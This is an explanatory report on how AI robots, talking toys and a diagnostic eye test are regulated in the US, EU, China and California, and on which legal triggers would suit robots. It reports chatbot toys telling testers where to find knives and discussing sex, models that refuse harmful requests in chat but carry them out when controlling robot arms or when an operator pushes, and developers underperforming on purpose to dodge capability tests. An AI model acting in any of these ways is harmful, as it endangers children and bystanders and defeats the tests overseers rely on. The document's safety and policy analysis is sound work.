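| San Mateo County ordinance, from an August 2026 resolution | Business use of a robot with a lithium-ion battery, cameras or sensors, and some autonomy, in a space open to workers or the public | Battery fires, other safety risks and lost jobs |
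| China's draft ethics standard | A humanoid robot | Contact with people, identification and emotional dependence |

### The American list of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on this list can't get the authorisation that most new electronic devices need before companies can import or sell them in the United States. National security agencies had found that foreign-made robots posed an unacceptable risk, and the FCC (2026) concluded that this finding legally required it to list them.

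Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives the full definition. Besides being foreign-made, a robot must meet all of these conditions:

- it can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground
- it operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation

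The definition excludes cars, trains, aircraft, underwater vehicles and medical devices, though foreign drones were already on the list. It also excludes fixed robots, so a foreign-made kitchen robot bolted to the floor can still get an authorisation, however large its AI model. New product models of foreign-made robot vacuum cleaners can't get one. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that an FCC official confirmed that robot vacuums meet the definition.

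The definition mentions AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere, but only as an example of control software. The amount of training behind them does not affect whether a robot is covered. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from.

A robot counts as foreign-made unless a company manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from parts worth $20,000. If $12,000 of that pays for American parts, the share is 60% and the robot is on the list. If the company switches to an American battery and raises the figure to $13,200, the share is 66% and the robot is off it. The software could be exactly the same, and a foreign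 company could have written all of it. (Tom's Hardware notes that the component test doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf goods, so a mass-market robot might only have to be made in the United States.)

Listing robots by where they are made is a poor match for the danger of hacking. The agencies had good reason to worry about that danger. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), they cited an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Sidley mentions a 2026 vulnerability that exposed such robots' camera feeds and maps of people's homes. But the list would omit an American robot with the same vulnerability and include a foreign robot with excellent security.

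Origin is a better test for the other concern, reliance on foreign suppliers. It might also help guard against sabotage, if a foreign government could order a manufacturer to take control of its robots. Even then, the software's origin would probably matter at least as much as the battery's.

A manufacturer can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but must apply by 1 January 2028. The application must state who owns the company, where the parts, design and software come from, and how the company plans to move production to the United States. According to Sidley, the plan must include the number of new employees and the planned square footage of the factory. None of the required information that Steptoe lists concerns how the robot behaves near people.

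The listing also lets people keep using robots they own and shops keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). It would have blocked changes to those models, including security patches, but the FCC issued a waiver the same day that lets manufacturers keep updating the software until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver probably helps owners of vulnerable robots more than the ban does.

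### San Mateo County's permits

On 11 August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, unanimously approved a resolution on humanoid robots in businesses. The resolution directed county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. It did not impose the permits and emergency kill switches that ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) describes as new requirements.

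The proposal behind the resolution, from Supervisor Ray Mueller, concerned untethered humanoids with at least some autonomy in places such as restaurants and shops. Cartwright (2026) reports in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* that a business applying for a permit would have to show that its robots had kill switches, met accessibility and sanitation standards, and had no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person on site would have to supervise the robots at all times.

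These conditions address the hazards of a humanoid more directly than anything in California's frontier law. On-site supervision would be especially demanding. KQED describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, whose humanoids clean homes and offices for $30 an hour while remote operators supervise them. A remote operator wouldn't meet Mueller's condition, and couldn't stop the robot if its connection failed. But a business that has to pay someone to watch its robot on site all day has much less reason to buy one. A kill switch also needs careful design, because cutting the power could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the switch.

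The ordinance that supervisors advanced 4–0 in September has a different trigger. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), it covers robots with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries that use cameras or sensors and have some autonomy in spaces open to workers or the public. They don't have to look human. The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports that the permits would apply only in unincorporated areas, outside city limits.

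Regulating the battery addresses one of the county's main worries. A damaged lithium-ion battery can keep heating itself and start a fire that firefighters need special equipment to put out. A spokesperson for the firefighters' union told the supervisors that such fires burn hotter and release more toxins than ordinary ones. That risk has little to do with the robot's intelligence or training compute.

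A permit rule triggered by the battery is poorly suited to preventing other injuries. A kitchen arm that plugs into the wall would need no permit, while a slow battery-powered floor cleaner might. The county could cover both by dropping the battery condition, but it would have less reason to spend the permit fees on firefighting equipment.

The ordinance also addresses lost jobs, one of the economic harms on Perlo and colleagues' list. Businesses must assess the economic impact of their robots. They must also either move any workers they replace to another job with at least equal pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay into a county retraining fund. A training-compute figure might vaguely indicate which robots could replace people. Asking employers whom they plan to replace is much more direct, although they have an incentive to understate the number.

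Mueller told KQED that the legislation wasn't meant to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it. That is hard to reconcile with the strict conditions in his August proposal, but it fits his other aim of collecting data. The county would learn from permits which businesses use robots, and where. If businesses also had to report injuries, the county could more easily notice when several involved the same model.

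There may not be much to count at first. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away because they still handle objects badly. A local labour council representative said that pilot projects had already begun in cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses. Both could be right, since companies often test robots long before they work well, and being unreliable does not make a robot safer. The ordinance still needed final adoption on 18 September and would take effect 30 days after adoption.

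### China's draft ethics standard

China's draft ethics standard for humanoids deals with contact with people, identification and emotional dependence. As a draft, it doesn't yet bind anyone.

The rules on contact concern the same kind of harm as force limits, but machinery law barely addresses emotional dependence. The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest by requiring manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. Dependence is almost the opposite problem, and force sensors would not detect it, since a lonely owner may come to depend on a humanoid because its company is so pleasant.

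Training compute is somewhat related to this harm, since a more capable language model can hold a better conversation. But a robot's face, voice and constant presence may matter more, and a company can give them to a robot that runs a small model. People also become attached to robot animals, which a standard limited to humanoids would not cover.

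## A talking toy and a diagnostic device

FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma talked to its owner through a model that was probably above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The bear told researchers where to find knives and discussed sex with them at length. IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease, uses much smaller networks, probably far below every threshold now in force. Yet American regulators didn't let its maker sell it until a clinical trial had shown how often it was wrong.

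### What Kumma said

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) is the annual report on dangerous toys from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The group bought four toys with built-in chatbots and managed to test three: Kumma, which cost $99; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

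Kumma sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up explicit subjects that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, which the researchers had selected.

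These were tests by adults, not records of harm to children. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did, and the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question.

The other two toys did better, though not perfectly. Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old to look for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Curio's rocket refused to answer most of the questions and stayed within its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used a similar model to Kumma's. If so, the difference came from the instructions and filters that each toy maker added.

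Miko 3's short memory probably also made it safer. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also meant that nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject.

### OpenAI cuts off the toy maker

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and within about a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, as Veltman (2025) reports in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*. Few regulators could have acted that fast. OpenAI didn't need a compute threshold to do so, because Kumma depended on its servers and its contract with FoloToy gave it grounds for the suspension.

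FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and carried out a safety audit. Combs (2025) reports that, according to PIRG, the company then changed the bear. Kumma had lost access to OpenAI's models but soon had a replacement. AFP found that FoloToy's website now said the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

In March 2026, PIRG looked at how easily a toy maker could get access to an AI model. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) reports that the group signed up as a developer with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

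FoloToy was also advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by then, although OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened another account. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, and that is a serious weakness in relying on the model's supplier to police toys.

Kumma seems to have improved. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). It isn't clear whether FoloToy achieved this with a better model or better filters.

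Two other toys failed. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, even though Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) had judged 27% of the outputs from another set of toys, including Miko 3, unsuitable for children. Publicity evidently persuaded one company to fix its bear, but other companies were still selling toys that gave unsuitable answers.

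### Who has duties when a company only integrates a model

PIRG tested the bear in the United States, but the EU's rules would apply if FoloToy sold it in Germany. FoloToy did no training that could count under the one-third rule, so OpenAI would remain the model's provider. FoloToy would be the provider of an AI system, the AI Act's term for the working software that someone builds around a model.

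Outside estimates put GPT-4o's training compute at a few times 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. OpenAI therefore has the EU's systemic-risk duties, as well as the duty to give documentation to companies like FoloToy. Because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, before the EU rules applied, it has until August 2027 to make the model comply.

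Full compliance probably wouldn't have prevented Kumma's conversations. None of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice is about explicit talk with a child, although harmful manipulation comes fairly close. Much of what Kumma said would have been unremarkable if an adult had asked ChatGPT for it. The danger came from the listener's age, which nobody can determine by testing the model alone.

FoloToy knew children would use its toy, but the AI Act currently places few obligations on the company. FoloToy must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also may not exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A toy that tells a child where to find matches doesn't clearly break either rule.

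The duties for high-risk systems would help much more. FoloToy would have to identify and reduce the bear's risks, consider specifically whether the bear could harm people under 18, and have a written agreement with OpenAI. These duties still apply directly to toys, but not to machinery.

But the European Union's July 2026 omnibus postponed the duties for AI in such products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

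Even then, a talking bear might not count as high-risk. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* explains that the EU's new toy law links high-risk status to AI that is a safety component and to toys that need an outside assessment. Toy makers can usually assess their own products if recognised standards cover all the relevant hazards. Those standards cover small parts and flammable fur well, but there doesn't appear to be one for conversation. The maker of a talking bear might need an outside assessment for that reason alone, which would help make the bear high-risk.

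Bertuzzi (2025), in *Manufacturers of toys using AI set to face strict AI Act regime*, reports that the toy industry considered the Commission's broad reading out of step with the AI Act. A company could also argue that a chatbot for entertainment isn't a safety component, but a chatbot that malfunctions and explains how to light matches can endanger a child.

### Europe's new toy law

The EU's Toy Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a toy's chemical, physical, mechanical and electrical hazards before selling it. They should also ensure, "where appropriate", that digital toys don't pose risks to children's mental health, according to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*. This provision covers Kumma much better than older toy law does. It could also apply to Miko 3, which told one researcher that it would feel very sad if the researcher left.

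The regulation doesn't fully apply for more than three years. According to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*, manufacturers must follow a 2009 directive until 1 August 2030, and shops can keep selling stock that met the old rules. The directive does require toys to be safe when children use them in foreseeable ways. A determined authority could use that requirement against a toy bear that gives advice about matches, but it would have to work out its own test for whether the conversation is safe.

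Security rules will arrive sooner. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* explains that the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, puts toys like these in a class that needs stricter checks. Those checks should make it harder for a stranger to take over a toy's microphone, but they won't make the toy's answers more suitable.

| Applies from | EU law | A talking toy | A diagnostic eye test |
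|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Covered, including its software | Covered, including its software |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Exempt, because medical device law applies |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products | Possibly covered | Covered if medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| 1 August 2030 | Toy Safety Regulation | Covered | Not covered |

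### California bans the toys

California has taken a simpler approach. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 867, which bans companies from making or selling toys with companion chatbots. The bill had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), and ends on 1 January 2031.

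The ban depends on who the product is for and what the chatbot can do. In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, a toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. Training compute is irrelevant, so a toy company can't avoid the ban by switching to a smaller model.

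A toy company might try to avoid the ban in other ways. Child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and Daily Voice reports that many of the listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. That setting alone shouldn't exempt a seller, because the definition also covers how a company designs and markets the toy. A forgetful toy like Miko 3 is a harder case because its maker could argue that it can't keep up a relationship, though the toy's calling itself a child's friend and companion would weaken that argument.

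The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, argues that toys on sale lack proper safeguards for the children they are aimed at (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that a ban denies children useful technology as well as harmful toys (*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, 2026). The ban treats Kumma and the Alilo bunny alike, but PIRG's latest tests of the two toys give some support to each side. Kumma's improvement suggests that a good safety standard could work, while the bunny's second failure suggests that waiting for companies to fix their toys voluntarily doesn't.

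A safety standard for conversation would still take time to write. US law limits lead in toys to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can check that in an afternoon. Testers would need hours of conversation to check a chatbot, and the company could change its model the next day.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents that, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many don't get. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary doctor's office check for the condition.

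A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough, then looks for signs of damage such as small bleeds. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. IDx-DR was the first device of this kind that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised, in April 2018.

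The company hasn't published the system's training compute. A generous guess would be ten image networks, each trained on a million samples 50 times over, at 10¹¹ operations per sample:

10 × 10⁶ × 50 × 10¹¹ = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is 2,000 times less than the EU's lowest threshold. The networks don't generate language, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply to them anyway.

Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues reported the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. Staff with no experience of eye photography ran the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. The company had locked the software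 before the trial, so it couldn't adjust the system as the results came in.

The analysis covered 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The test correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity), against a target of 85%. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease (its specificity), against a target of 82.5%. Both results are adjusted because the trial deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been slightly below the target.

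These results are old and describe the version that the company tested in 2017. They also show that an authorised device can still make many errors. If a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 have the disease, the software should find about 87 and miss 13. It should also refer about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be false alarms. Those error rates may be acceptable for patients who would otherwise get no examination, but they are a bigger problem for someone who skips a specialist's appointment because the software found nothing, especially since the test doesn't look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

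### Intended use and risk

The FDA regulates a product as a medical device based on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. It puts each device in one of three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as tongue depressors, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Class III includes pacemakers and other devices whose failure could kill, and these generally need the most demanding review.

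The FDA put IDx-DR in Class II. No similar device existed, so the company used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA's decision set conditions for later products of the same type, including clinical evidence, user training and clear labels. It also limited IDx-DR to a particular camera and to adults with diabetes who hadn't already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Competitors have since come to market by showing that their tests are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

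The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency says is incomplete, passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025. The agency had recently been authorising more than 200 a year, so the list probably had around 1,500 by late 2026. Most of the devices analyse medical images. Few of the companies on the list had to run a trial as demanding as the one for IDx-DR. Many used existing images to show that their device was equivalent to an older one.

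A product's intended use, as its developer states it, may not match how people use it. A general chatbot may comment on a photograph of someone's retina, but the FDA may not treat it as a medical device if its developer says it isn't for diagnosis. OpenAI likewise said its models weren't for young children, but other companies put them in toys such as Kumma. A regulator has to look at how a company sells a product and what people do with it, as well as the terms of service.

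### Approving changes in advance

Software changes more often than a pacemaker does, and a full review of every update would be slow. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to support a second camera. It would say which new images it will train on, keep a separate set for testing, and promise not to release the update if sensitivity falls below 87%. Adding a test for glaucoma would change the device's intended use, so the company would need to submit a new application.

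A change control plan would cover even a retraining run of 10¹⁷ operations, because a run that small could still ruin the device's accuracy. But the FDA approves the method for testing changes and doesn't check each result before release, so the plan relies on the company to test its own changes honestly.

EU medical device law also starts from intended purpose and risk. Software that provides information for a diagnosis is usually in Class IIa or higher, which means a notified body has to assess it. Because of that assessment, AI in the software will also fall under the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028. The delay matters less here than for toys, because medical device law already requires clinical evidence. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into medical device law, as the omnibus has since done for machinery.

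### Paying for harm afterwards

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. However much compute was used to train the AI, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

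A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective if a defect seems likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. A company remains liable for faults it introduces through later updates. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or, in some cases, from a warehouse company or online marketplace. This could help a family that bought a bear from a seller in China.

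A child who burned a hand after following a toy's instructions for lighting a match would have a reasonable claim. The family might also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. But the developer could reply that the model was suitable for adults and that the fault lay in putting it in a toy. If the toy's explicit talk merely upset the child, the child would probably have no claim, because psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised.

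Liability works even less well for a missed diagnosis. The eye test is known to miss about 13 in 100 cases, so one miss doesn't show that the software was defective. The patient may not learn of the mistake until years later, when it is hard to prove that earlier treatment would have saved their sight. If an update lowered the test's sensitivity from 87% to 77%, no single patient could tell, but a trial with 198 diseased patients could probably detect the drop before the company released the update.

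Advance review can miss harms too. Even a trial of 900 people can easily miss a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, and reviewers can't foresee every conversation a child might have with a toy. Liability covers harms that nobody thought to test for, and gives companies a reason to keep looking for them. It also compensates injured people. But compensation can't restore someone's sight, and a small toy company may close before it has to pay.

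### If the two products exchanged models

FoloToy could have built Kumma on a language model trained with as little compute as the kitchen robot's, below every threshold. Such a model could still tell a child that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer. OpenAI could not have cut off FoloToy's access to that model, but California's ban would still apply to the bear.

If the maker of the eye test rebuilt it on a model as large as Grok 4, the model's developer would have to publish a safety framework and test for catastrophic risks. Neither would show how many cases of retinopathy the new version missed, so patients would still depend on the FDA to ask for evidence. In 2025, the Kumma toy ran on a model above the EU's threshold, but there was no effective check on what it would say to a child. The eye test used a model far below the threshold, and its error rate had been published.

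## Other triggers, tested on the same systems

A legal trigger could be almost any fact about a machine, what it has done or who made it. The table below applies eight possible triggers to five systems: OpenVLA, the research robot model trained with about 10²³ operations; ER 2, Google's robot planner, which may inherit more than 10²⁵ operations from a frontier model; a Waymo robotaxi; Swift, the racing drone; and Kumma, the talking bear, as FoloToy first sold it, with GPT-4o.

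| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Catches needlessly | When it can be known | How easily avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics compute line at 10²³ | OpenVLA, probably ER 2 | Swift, Kumma, possibly Waymo | Student projects built on downloaded models | Before training | Fairly easily, with a smaller base model |
| Tested capability | OpenVLA and ER 2, if they score well enough | Anything without a suitable test | Skilled robots behind good guards | After training | Fairly easily, by doing badly on purpose |
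| Physical limits | Waymo, Swift, strong robots running OpenVLA or ER 2 | Kumma, and any model not yet in a machine | Machines without AI | At the design stage | With difficulty, since a weaker or slower machine is usually safer |
| Intended use | Waymo, Kumma | Swift, and robot models without a stated use | Harmless products in a risky category | Before sale | Easily, by changing the label |
| Autonomy | Waymo, Swift, unsupervised robots | Kumma, robots with a nominal supervisor | Robot vacuum cleaners | At the design stage, though an update can change it | Easily, by naming a supervisor |
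| Units in use | Waymo, Kumma if it sells well | Swift, OpenVLA in laboratories | Popular harmless gadgets | After sales begin | Fairly easily, by splitting the fleet |
| Incidents | Any of the five | All of them until something goes wrong | Products whose users were at fault | After the event | Easily, by not reporting |
| Company's research spending | ER 2, Waymo, the model inside Kumma | OpenVLA, Swift, FoloToy itself | Harmless products from large companies | Every year | With difficulty, if affiliates count |

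Only incidents could bring in all five, and by then someone may be hurt.

### A compute line for robots

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a precedent for a lower threshold, applying one of 10²³ to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". According to Heim and Koessler, outside estimates put one model above that threshold by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to find out whether the threshold was set at the right level.

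The order's wording would not work for robots, because robot data usually accounts for only a small part of a robot model's training. A threshold for models trained "primarily" on robot data would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. Defining robot models by their output would cover OpenVLA but leave out ER 2, which outputs only text. The rule would probably have to cover any model that controls a robot, so it would depend partly on how the model is used.

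If a threshold of 10²³ FLOP applied to robot models and counted inherited compute, it would cover nine of the 26 in Epoch AI's dataset, including GR00T-N1.5, RT-2 and OpenVLA, but not π0.5 or Helix. OpenVLA is a research model, while Helix runs a humanoid that its maker's former head of product safety considered strong enough to fracture a skull. The training compute of these two models differs by only 25%, which is less than the likely error in the estimates.

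Lowering the threshold to 10²² would bring in both Helix and π0.5, for a total of 15 models. It would also bring in research models such as Tsinghua University's RDT-1B, at 4.1 × 10²², and Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, at 2.3 × 10²². Swift's training compute would still be about 20,000 times too small.

Heim and Koessler's two tests for a specialised threshold are whether compute is linked to risk and whether the number of developers is manageable. Robotics does badly on both. The best evidence on driving, from Waymo, links more compute to fewer failures. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²³ operations costs only about $70,000, and one of 10²² about $7,000. Many developers would pay much less because they start from a free model. The small Gemma model that π0.6 starts from already took about 10²³ operations to train, so a student who taught it to stack cups with twenty demonstrations would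 be close to or over a 10²³ threshold.

A regulator could get a more useful list by asking companies to register the robots they sell than by setting a compute threshold, and that list would include Helix however much compute was used to train it. A threshold could still be useful if the duty it triggered were very light, such as a one-page notice. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should go with light requirements, and the notices would give the regulator a list of everyone training robot models, which it currently lacks.

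### Testing what a robot can do

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks. Applying this idea to robots requires good tests. Few existed when Perlo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, but researchers have published several since.

Some triggers measure skill. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that on the RoboDojo benchmark, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 22.48%. A skill-based trigger could have caught that jump, which no rule about robot training would have covered. It would also have to specify which skill matters. DM0.5, the robot model ranked just below Astra, succeeded in 16.75% of the tasks that needed precision, compared with Astra's 4%.

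A robot with a high skill score isn't necessarily dangerous, and a clumsy one with strong arms might be worse, so other benchmarks measure safety directly. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scene that need the same movements, so a robot can't appear safe because it was too clumsy to do the harmful task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 basic scenarios in 13 categories and finds that changing the scene or the camera's view reduces safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight vision-language-action models on physical hazards, including clutter. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) examines how models propose to respond to risks and finds that they can judge a risk correctly without offering a workable response.

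*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is the most direct test of whether chatbot safety carries over to robots. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. For example, an operator asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave six general-purpose models the same information in six ways, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the written version to 47% when the models controlled the arm.

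The models varied widely around that average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, and the other two models with freely downloadable weights also got much worse. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase, and the two OpenAI models never acted unsafely in more than 10% of episodes.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports a less comforting result for closed models. The researchers gave seven of them harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they chose where to move the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

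Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra. A regulator using Alt's benchmark would probably consider it fairly safe, while one using Sun and colleagues' benchmark would not. The studies used different tasks and different controls. Alt's models could call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", while most of Sun and colleagues' models had to direct the movement themselves. Neither study shows which difference matters most.

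Results can change with the type of command the model gives, even on the same robot. Astra never refused to put a screwdriver into a toaster when it chose gripper positions, but it refused half the time when it set the angles of the arm's joints, on the grounds that it couldn't verify the toaster was unplugged and cool. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a robot and the commands available to the model as a single unit for testing. If either changes, the old result may no longer apply. A base model's developer can't test every such combination, because customers will build new ones.

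Testing has become faster. Leet and colleagues set up a small benchmark of four tasks in under two days, and each further model then took three to eight hours. But testing real robots still involves problems that testing chatbots doesn't. In an earlier evaluation, Astra's unsafe movements damaged the hardware and eventually stopped the tests.

Before any of these scores can serve as a trigger, someone has to decide which developers must run the test. If every developer must, the score doesn't reduce anyone's burden. For frontier models, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests compute as the first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. Robots need a different filter because compute selects so few of them.

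### Limits on the body, the use and the autonomy

Physical limits make a good first filter. Standards bodies and aviation regulators already use force, mass and impact energy, and a manufacturer can measure all three before selling a product. Such limits would cover Waymo's cars, Swift and any strong robot, whatever model it runs.

But a robot can do harm with little force. In one of Alt's tasks, an arm puts a Salmonella culture into a refrigerator meant for chemical reagents, and in another it mixes bleach with acid. Neither takes more force than putting away milk. Physical limits would also miss Kumma, which had no moving parts worth measuring. Defenders of physical limits can fairly reply that the limits aren't meant to address poisons or conversation, and that a robot that stays within them is still much less likely to break someone's arm.

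Intended use covers some of what they miss. American regulators examined the diabetic eye test because of its intended use, and California could ban toys like Kumma on the same basis. Perlo and colleagues would have manufacturers state the settings in which a robot is designed to work, and suggest that lawmakers could then forbid its use elsewhere. This suits a robotaxi but works less well for a general-purpose humanoid, because its maker could describe it as a warehouse assistant and then sell it to people who want help in the kitchen. Regulators would again have to look beyond the maker's description. OpenVLA has no single intended use to examine until someone builds a product with it.

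Autonomy is an attractive trigger because nobody is there to correct an unsupervised machine. It would cover Waymo and Swift. But a company can often avoid it by employing someone to watch a screen. The trigger may also become less useful as robots improve, because it won't help a regulator choose among robots if nearly all of them are autonomous. Perlo and colleagues expect many embodied systems to be fully automated, the equivalent of Level 5 for cars.

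Human supervision doesn't always make a robot safer, either. When a model in Alt's study declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pressed it to comply up to three times, first by reassuring it and then by claiming authority. The models gave in about twice as often when controlling robots as in chat. A rule that relaxed requirements whenever a person was in charge would not address this danger.

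### Counting machines and incidents

Fleet size indicates how many people a shared fault could reach. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar trigger, putting extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes that large users of robots report where the machines work, which tasks they do and for how many hours. Certain changes would then prompt a review. In Liu's warehouse example, one trigger is a rise of more than 20% in robots' operating hours within a year while people's hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. Another is a single platform controlling over half of a region's automated warehouse work. Liu says these numbers are only illustrative. The proposal is mainly about jobs and market power, but the reports would also help with safety because they would include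 safety incidents and each model's version.

Any fleet threshold rests on an assumption about how often the robots injure people. At one injury per million hours and 2,000 working hours a year, a fleet of 500 robots causes about one injury a year. At one injury per 10,000 hours, five robots cause as many. A threshold of 500 would be sensible at the lower rate but far too high at the higher one, and nobody knows the rate when sales begin. The best answer is to require basic safety from the first robot and use the threshold only for additional duties.

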